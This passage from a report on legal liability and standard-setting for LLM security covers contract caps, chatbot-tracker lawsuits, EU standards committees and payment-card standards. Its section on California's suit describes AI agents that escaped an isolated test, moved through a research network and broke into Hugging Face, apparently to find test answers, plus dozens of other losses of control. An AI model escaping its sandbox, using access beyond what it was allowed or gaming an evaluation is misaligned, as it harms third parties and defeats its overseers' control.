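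Following a standard is seldom a complete defence. Hand's court took a similar view of industry custom in a 1932 decision about two tugs that lost their barges in a storm. The tugs had no working radios and missed the weather warnings. Most tug owners didn't supply radios, but the court still held these owners liable, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. An LLM developer could lose on similar reasoning even if every competitor also let its agents send private data to any address.

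Some states give standards more weight. Since 2018, Ohio has offered a defence against certain data breach claims to businesses whose security programmes reasonably conform to a recognised framework, such as the NIST Cybersecurity Framework. This encourages businesses to prepare for attacks, but how much it improves security depends on what the framework covers. A company could conform to a general cybersecurity framework without ever testing its assistant against emails that contain malicious instructions.

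### How contracts move losses

Software contracts often limit what a supplier must pay when something goes wrong. Suppose the accounting firm pays $30,000 a year for the assistant, and the contract caps the supplier's liability at one year's fees. If a flaw in the assistant causes the $5 million breach, the firm can recover at most $30,000 from the supplier. Other common clauses exclude lost profits or make the customer responsible for how it configures the tool.

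The cap also weakens the supplier's reason to prevent the breach. At a 2% chance a year, the supplier's expected annual payment to this accounting firm is only $600. A safer design that cost the supplier $1,000 per customer would cost it more than it saved in payments, although the design would save the accounting firm far more. The supplier might still build it to protect its reputation. A larger customer could negotiate a higher cap for data breaches, but a small accounting firm usually has to accept the standard terms.

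American courts generally enforce caps on liability in contracts between businesses, though many make an exception for gross negligence. British courts can refuse to apply an unreasonable cap in a company's standard terms. A cap doesn't bind a firm's clients, who never signed the contract, and no contract can remove the firm's duty to report a breach.

A lawsuit over a breach at Mixpanel, an analytics company that OpenAI used, combines negligence and contract claims. The hackers took names, email addresses, locations and other details. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Mixpanel Face Class Action Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2025), a California resident alleges that both companies broke their common-law duties and an "implied contract" to protect users' information. A court infers an implied contract from how the parties dealt with each other, so the contract claim doesn't depend on a written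 promise about security.

### California's suit over the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, but KQED reports that they exploited an unknown flaw in a service and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. OpenAI said the agents had reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the test answers. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded in August that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

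California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names two general laws, one against unfair competition and one on public nuisance. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from them. The table separates his allegations from what OpenAI and METR have said.

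| Subject | California's allegation | Other accounts |
|---|---|---|
| The attack | Hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days | OpenAI confirms the break-in; METR found that about 700 agents joined it |
| Foreseeability | OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment, without proper oversight | OpenAI says every major AI lab has identified the same challenge |
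| Warning signs | In the weeks before, OpenAI ignored or missed evidence that agents had escaped | Boone reports no specific reply |
| Other incidents | OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing | Boone reports no specific reply |
| Cooperation | OpenAI obstructed the investigation and answered subpoenas with little beyond public material | OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office |

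The court has not yet ruled on these allegations. Foreseeability is likely to be central to the dispute, much as P is in Hand's test. If OpenAI knew in June that its agents were escaping, a serious attack was much easier to predict. The complaint's opening account doesn't show how many of the 80 incidents OpenAI knew about before the attack. This weakens them as evidence, because any it discovered in September can't show what it should have done in July.

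The unfair competition claim relies partly on deception. Bonta alleges that OpenAI promised secure test environments and constant oversight but did not follow its own policies. The court can compare those promises with OpenAI's records. Public nuisance may be harder to prove, because the state must show harm to a right shared by the public, and Hugging Face is one company. Bonta argues that similar tests endanger any computer connected to the internet. The complaint also lists attacks on other targets, including foreign government databases with "sensitive health information". This may refer to the Medicare portal, where OpenAI has said it found no evidence that anyone accessed patients' records.

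States other than California are also investigating. Alabama Attorney General Steve Marshall announced a subpoena to OpenAI on August 24, after a group of states wrote to the company (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* reports that the group believes OpenAI may have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws. A letter or subpoena asks for information and doesn't establish that a company broke the law.

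### Class actions over chatbot trackers

Several private lawsuits accuse chatbot companies of letting advertising trackers collect users' conversations. They rely largely on wiretapping laws, since a tracker can make a user's browser send information to another company while the user is chatting. California's law, which dates from 1967, requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent to its recording and allows damages of $5,000 per violation without proof of financial loss. One violation for each of a million users would come to $5 billion, so even a doubtful claim can pressure a company to settle.

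Two of the suits ended without a ruling on whether the companies had done anything wrong:

- **Perplexity, Meta and Google:** A suit filed on March 31, 2026 alleged that trackers gave Meta and Google full access to users' conversations, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The plaintiff dropped it on May 1 but could file again, as PPC Land's *Perplexity data lawsuit dropped but the privacy questions remain* reports.
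- **Lim v. OpenAI:** The plaintiff dropped this suit on May 13 and can also file again, according to the blogger p4sc4l.

Another California user, Amargo Couture, sued OpenAI on the day Lim's case ended. The *Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed by her lawyers at Bursor & Fisher, alleges that OpenAI placed Meta and Google trackers on ChatGPT's website and disclosed sensitive queries through them. Couture seeks to represent everyone in the United States who has typed a query on the site. According to the complaint, Meta's tracker can attach a cookie containing a user's Facebook ID, which would connect a visit to a named person. LeakyLM, the study of chatbot trackers published the same month, found a Google tracker on ChatGPT but no Meta tracker. OpenAI could have changed its website before the researchers looked, so the study doesn't disprove the allegation about Meta.

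OpenAI's main defence is that Couture consented by accepting terms and a privacy policy that said it might disclose prompts to third parties, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026). Couture's amended complaint quotes OpenAI marketing that called ChatGPT a "healthcare ally" that 40 million people a day consult. She says OpenAI encourages people to tell the chatbot things they would otherwise tell only a doctor or close friend. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI asks a judge to toss an amended ChatGPT privacy suit* (2026) reported in August that Judge Marilyn Huff had tentatively scheduled a November 2 hearing on OpenAI's request to dismiss the case.

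A general clause about "third parties" in a policy few people read is weak evidence that a user agreed to send a health question to an advertising company. But Couture also has to show that the trackers received the contents of communications. A full question would clearly qualify, while a random chat address alone probably wouldn't. A chat's title falls between the two, because it can reveal that a user asked about bankruptcy without including any words she typed.

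Judges have ruled differently in similar cases. In June 2026, a federal judge let a wiretap claim over Meta's tracker proceed against the online pharmacy Express Scripts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Express Scripts Loses Bid to Dismiss Meta Pixel Wiretap Suit* (2026). Such a ruling means only that the alleged conduct would break the law if it were proved. Another California judge dismissed a suit accusing Google of using Gemini to track private messages, because the plaintiffs hadn't been specific enough about the data Google accessed. Law360's *Google Slips Suit Over Alleged AI Spying On Users, For Now* reports that they may try again.

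A third ruling could affect companies that supply models. Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025) describes a case against ConverseNow, whose AI assistant takes orders for restaurants. The judge asked whether the company was capable of using callers' data for its own purposes, not whether it had done so. Under that test, a provider that reserves the right to train on customers' conversations could count as an eavesdropper even if it never trains on them. A contract that bars the provider from using the data for its own purposes would then protect the provider as well as the accounting firm's clients.

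## Who should set the standards

Most legal duties that apply to LLM tools don't specify how much security is enough. The GDPR requires security "appropriate" to the risk, American courts ask what was reasonable, and the AI Act relies on European standards for the details. Whoever settles those details has to make technical decisions, such as how to test a filter against attackers who adapt, and decisions about whose interests come first, such as how much convenience the accounting firm should give up to protect its clients' tax files. Expertise in attacks doesn't entitle anyone to make the second kind of decision, which determines how much risk other people bear.

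The main candidates are the companies that build the models, open communities such as OWASP, formal standards bodies, government agencies, sector regulators, courts, and insurers. A good standard-setter understands the attacks, can revise its rules as fast as attackers change their methods, answers to the people a leak would harm, and can make companies comply.

### The companies that build the models

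Oracle, which sells database software and AI tools, has helped to write AI standards and wants them to be "ethical, trustworthy, and accessible to all". An executive used the phrase in a post quoted in *Bias baked in* (2025), a critical report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying.

Model companies can make a strong case that they have technical knowledge outsiders lack. For example, OpenAI keeps GPT-Red private, so no outside committee can test a model against it. But companies can share such knowledge. Gray Swan gave two government institutes all the attacks from its competition, and a law could require more sharing of this kind.

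Companies can also set standards much faster than any other candidate. They can change their own tests within days, while the European cybersecurity standard for high-risk AI is still a draft more than three years after the Commission first asked for it.

The argument also assumes, and this is its weakest part, that companies want strict rules because leaks drive customers away. Customers can't punish a supplier for a leak they never discover, and contracts often cap what a supplier has to pay. The client whose tax file leaks usually isn't the supplier's customer.

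The EU came closest to letting model companies write their own rules with its code of practice for general-purpose models. Independent chairs led the drafting, but Corporate Europe Observatory reports that the companies had workshops with the chairs that other groups could not attend. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) relays a later report by the Observatory that large companies had pressed the Commission to weaken the text. The US government's mission to the EU also sent a letter opposing the code. The companies' lobbying suggests that they wanted less demanding rules, but it doesn't show how much they gained. Most leading Western developers signed the finished code in 2025, but signing was voluntary and Meta refused.

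### Open professional communities

Engineers built much of the internet on standards from the Internet Engineering Task Force, an open community whose documents anyone can read and help write. David Clark, one of the internet's early designers, described its method in 1992 as "rough consensus and running code". OWASP works similarly, publishing free documents with contributions from people who attack and defend software every day. In 2026 it published a new list of LLM risks and took in the Agent Control Standard, which no government had requested.

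However, not everyone the rules affect takes part, even when anyone can. An accounting firm's client, for example, is unlikely to join a discussion about where to put hooks in an agent platform. Taking part requires time and expertise, which employers often pay for, and several security vendors sponsor OWASP's list.

The comparison with the internet also leaves out a difference in incentives. Engineers had good reason to follow the internet's protocols without any regulator, because a computer that doesn't use them can't exchange data with other computers. But an assistant built without regard to security advice still works well until somebody attacks it. Open communities are therefore better placed to set formats that let products work together than to make a reluctant company spend money on security.

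### Standards bodies with a public mandate

Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation, who has long taken part in European standard-setting, describes it as a "public-private partnership". The law sets the requirements, and standards supply the technical detail. She accepts that laws would be even more complex if they had to contain all that detail. The European Commission can also reject a finished standard, so in theory the public keeps control of the goals while specialists work out how to meet them.

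Corporate Europe Observatory disputes that this works well, because companies dominate the committees. It studied JTC 21, the joint committee that writes standards for the AI Act, and three of the national committees that contribute to it.

| Committee | Industry | Academia | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21 (143 members identified) | 55%, including consultancies | 16%, including think tanks | 9% |
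| France | More than half | 18% | 4% |
| United Kingdom (89 members) | Over half | About 20% | 2 members |
| Netherlands (52 members) | 30 members (58%) | Not given | Fewer organisations than Philips has branches on the committee |

The national figures matter because national bodies vote on the drafts. The consumer groups and trade unions that the EU pays to take part have no vote. A multinational can join the national body in each country where it has an office. One expert described hearing people from seven countries voice similar opinions, and then "you realise they all have the same line manager". Microsoft employees regularly lead at least three national delegations, though each leader has to present the position that the delegation's committee has agreed.

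The JTC 21 figures are estimates because Corporate Europe Observatory found most of the members through LinkedIn and couldn't confirm every membership. In its January 2025 *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)*, the European Commission counted more than 200 experts. It accepted that industry had a majority but called this "a functional feature of standards", which need technical input.

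By February 2026 the European Commission had given the Ombudsman a different picture, citing a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. The classification of consultants might explain the discrepancy. Companies account for 54 of the 143 people that Corporate Europe Observatory found, or 38%, and industry has a majority only if the 24 consultants are counted as part of it. Counting them as independents could produce the opposite result for much the same people. Outsiders can't check, because the survey results are on a closed platform. Even the Commission can see only which national body appointed each expert, not who employs them.

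Companies don't always get the standard they want, even with a majority on the committee. According to an expert on the committee, large technology companies pushed for ISO/IEC 42001, which a Microsoft employee had edited, to serve as the AI Act's quality-management standard. ISO/IEC 42001 treats risk mainly as risk to the organisation, and the expert warned that this definition would have let companies weigh profit against people's rights. The Commission found the standard unsuitable, and the committee wrote a different one, but the dispute delayed the start of that work by more than a year.

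Better representation would not resolve a dilemma that some commentators see when a legislature leaves value questions to a standards committee. The committee arguably lacks the legitimacy to answer them itself, but if it waits for groups with opposing interests to agree, it may never get an answer. *Standardised bias?*, an article on European standards bodies, describes this dilemma in relation to bias in AI. The same difficulty would arise if a committee tried to decide how many successful prompt injection attacks by email to tolerate.

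### The Ombudsman's inquiry and the Court's ruling

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions but can't overrule them. The group wanted the Commission to disclose who the experts worked for, whom the consultants represented and what happened in meetings. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on September 26.

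The Commission had told the group that it was "not responsible for the content" that the standards bodies produce. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Anjinho found this hard to reconcile with rulings by the EU's Court of Justice, which held in 2016 that the Commission must subject the work to "detailed monitoring". The Commission then accepted responsibility for monitoring. It reported that seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers, and that about a dozen had reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems, including with the requirements' level of detail.

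It decided against applying the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Such a rule would shut out AI companies and their expertise. That is a good reason to let their employees take part, but not a reason to withhold the names of their employers from the public.

Much of the dispute concerned a 2024 ruling by the Court of Justice. Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, had asked the Commission for copies of harmonised standards, including some on toy safety. The Commission refused, to protect the commercial interests of CEN, whose members sell the standards. The Court sided with the organisations. According to IPPT's *Toy safety standards part of EU law* (2024), the Court held that the standards are part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that the rule of law creates an overriding public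 interest in disclosing them. Parents need to be able to read the standards to check whether a toy meets the law.

The Commission reads the ruling narrowly. A standard has no legal effect until the Official Journal cites it, so in the Commission's view the public has no similar right to see drafts, minutes or experts' contributions. In the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* in April 2026, Anjinho pointed out that the Court had not decided whether an overriding public interest might also require disclosure of minutes and lists of participants. On the Commission's reading, a job applicant whose CV leaked from a recruitment tool could ask to read the cited cybersecurity standard but would have no similar right to find out which company had proposed the clause excusing measures that are not "reasonably attainable".

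Anjinho closed the inquiry on November 25, 2026. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. She was satisfied that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them and is working to involve civil society more. But she encouraged it to use "the means at its disposal" to make the standards bodies more open, and made a series of suggestions. The European Ombudsman announced the request two days later. The Commission remains free to decide how to deal with the secrecy of the drafting.

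### A government agency with technical staff

Karen Yeung, a law professor at the University of Birmingham, and Patricia Shaw, who runs Beyond Reach Consulting, think the European Commission should take charge of the most contested standards. It could issue "common specifications", which the AI Act allows as a substitute for harmonised standards. In the university's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, Yeung calls for "open, transparent public dialogue and deliberation".

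Supporters of having the European Commission set the standards argue that a rule affecting people who never agreed to it should come from a body that answers to them, and the Commission answers to the European Parliament and the courts. They add that a public body can step in when a private committee misses its deadlines. One objection is that reviewing ten draft standards is much easier than writing them, and the Commission's guidance on high-risk AI was also late. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans for common specifications but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

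An agency can compensate for limited expertise by inviting outsiders to attack its proposals. In 1997 NIST opened a public competition for a new encryption standard, and cryptographers around the world spent years trying to break the entries. The winning design, by two Belgians, became AES, which still protects much of the world's data. But in 2006 NIST also published a random number generator that the National Security Agency (NSA) had helped design. In 2013, leaked documents suggested that the NSA had planted a weakness in it, and NIST advised people to stop using it. A government can have reasons to want weak security, so an agency's drafts need as much outside scrutiny as a company's.

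### Sector regulators

In its 2023 white paper on AI, the British government left existing regulators to apply shared principles in the fields they already knew. It said it "will not assign rules or risk levels to entire sectors or technologies".

A health regulator understands what a leaked diagnosis can do to a patient, and a tax or finance regulator knows what criminals do with income records. These regulators already have inspectors and legal powers, such as the FTC's authority under its Safeguards Rule, so they can act without waiting for a new law.

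Hospitals, banks and accountants may all buy the same assistant, so if each sector's regulator set its own standards, each would have to learn separately how the assistant fails. These regulators mainly supervise the organisations that use the tool, and they may have no authority over the software company or the model provider, which could fix a flaw for everyone. Sector regulators are better placed to decide which data an assistant may handle than how to test the model inside it.

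### Courts and insurers

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by the legal scholar Gabriel Weil (2024), argues for strict liability and compulsory insurance. Under this approach, nobody has to write a detailed standard in advance. A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes will look for the cheapest way to prevent it, and it knows its own product better than any official does.

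*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), by the economist Steven Shavell, compares lawsuits after harm with safety rules set in advance. Liability works better when companies know more about the risks than regulators do, and it saves public money because courts act only when harm occurs. Regulation works better when companies couldn't pay for all the harm or could escape being sued. Developers of LLM tools know more about the risks than regulators, but a small software company couldn't pay for a leak affecting thousands of customers, and customers can't sue over a leak they haven't noticed. Shavell's analysis therefore favours some minimum rules in advance, with liability on top.

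Insurers can sometimes raise standards faster than courts. When ransomware losses rose around 2020, many insurers stopped offering cyber cover to businesses without two-factor authentication. They could do this because they had plenty of claims to learn from. Claims involving LLM tools are still scarce, and insurers may decline a risk they can't estimate. Since January 2026, standard clauses have let American insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies.

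The table rates all six candidates on the four tests.

| Candidate | Technical knowledge | Speed | Accountability to people harmed | Power to enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model companies | Highest on models | Days or weeks | Weak | Over their own products and customers |
| Open communities | High | Months | Weak | None |
| Standards bodies | High | Years | Some, through public comments and the Commission's review | Only through laws and contracts |
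| Government agency | Depends on whom it can hire | Months or years | Strong | Strong, if the law grants it |
| Sector regulators | High on harm, lower on models | Fast under existing rules | Strong within the sector | Strong, mostly over deployers |
| Courts and insurers | Borrowed from experts and past claims | Slow for courts, faster for insurers | Strong for people who can prove harm | Strong, but mostly after the harm |

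### The payment-card precedent

In 2004, Visa, Mastercard and their main competitors published the first version of PCI DSS, a private standard that tells businesses how to protect card data. They later set up a council to maintain it. The card companies enforce the standard through the banks that process payments, which can pass penalties on to a shop or stop it from taking cards. The largest merchants need a yearly assessment, usually by an approved outside assessor, while many small ones fill in a questionnaire.

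The scheme looks strong on knowledge and enforcement, since retailers can ignore OWASP's advice but few can do without card payments. Its results are less impressive. Heartland, a payment processor, passed its assessment in 2008, the year intruders began stealing data on about 130 million cards from it. The retailer Target passed in September 2013, about two months before thieves started taking some 40 million card numbers. A Visa executive said in 2009 that no breached business had yet been found to be compliant at the time of its breach. This claim is hard to disprove, because investigators can usually find some requirement the business had not met.

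Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2019), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, tested six commercial certification scanners on a shopping website they had built, into which they could insert 35 known flaws. None of the scanners fully followed the scanning guidelines, and some certified the site while it still had serious flaws. They also scanned 1,203 real shopping sites and found that 86% had at least one violation that should have disqualified them from certification. Verizon, which sells assessments, reported that only 27.9% of the organisations it studied in 2019 kept up full compliance between yearly checks.

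These studies show that checking was weak, but they don't show that the standard was useless. Nearly every business that took cards had to follow it, so researchers had few comparable businesses outside it to study. Without the standard, many shops would probably have kept storing full card details.

The scheme also guards against losses to the companies that wrote it. It covers card numbers, whose theft costs banks and card companies money, but not a shopper's address or purchase history. Retailers complained to the US Congress in 2009 that it moved the cost of fraud onto them. Shoppers had no vote on the scheme. A security standard written by model companies could similarly focus on stolen weights and misuse of their models, and give less attention to leaked tax files.

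Model providers would also find such a scheme harder to enforce. A few card networks control access to most customers, but if one model provider cuts off a developer, the developer can switch to a competitor or download an open model.

### Dividing the work

No candidate does well on all four criteria, so most serious proposals divide the job. Typically, the law sets the goal, specialists write and revise the tests, and an independent party checks the product. The table compares four ways of dividing the job.

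| Division | What it requires | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| European model: law sets goals, standards bodies write the details, and most providers of high-risk systems assess themselves | Standards that arrive on time; officials able to reject a weak draft; authorities that inspect products | Standards arrive late; companies shape them out of public view; providers choose easy tests |
| Yeung and Shaw's "twin track": standards bodies handle compatibility and basic safety, and the Commission handles contested matters | A clear rule for sorting the topics; enough technical staff at the Commission | Somebody labels a contested choice as technical; the political track stalls |
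| Law adopts a private standard, as Nevada did with PCI DSS for businesses that take cards | A private body that already has expertise and keeps its text current | The private body changes the legal duty without asking voters; its members' interests come first |
| Law sets goals, a public institute runs attack tests that change regularly, and independent auditors check each product | Legal access to models and logs; secure storage for attacks; money and skilled staff | Developers train on old tests; the attacks leak; auditors please the companies that pay them |

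Yeung and Shaw's division is harder to apply to security than it looks. A standards body could set the format for signing connector descriptions, because almost everybody wants connectors to work together safely. By Yeung and Shaw's criteria, the Commission should decide how often an assistant may leak a client's file, because the supplier pays for stronger protection and the client suffers without it. But many clauses raise both kinds of question, such as one that sets the number of attacks in a test, since using fewer attacks makes the test cheaper and weaker. Yeung and Shaw say that their sorting rule needs more work.

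AISI and CAISI already have some of the staff and test attacks that a public institute would need to run a changing test. They would also need the power to demand access to companies' products, because a company with a weak product has little reason to volunteer.

Auditors are independent in practice only if the companies they check don't control their work. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a test of this with factories in Gujarat, India. Factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report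 a false pass, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

The same arrangement would suit LLM tools, with a levy on suppliers paying for the audits and the institute repeating a sample of the tests. It would be harder to run, because repeating an attack on an assistant is less likely to give the same result than measuring a chimney again. A second team may break an assistant that the first team couldn't, even if the first team did its job honestly. The institute would have to judge whether auditors made a competent attempt, which only people with the same skills can do.
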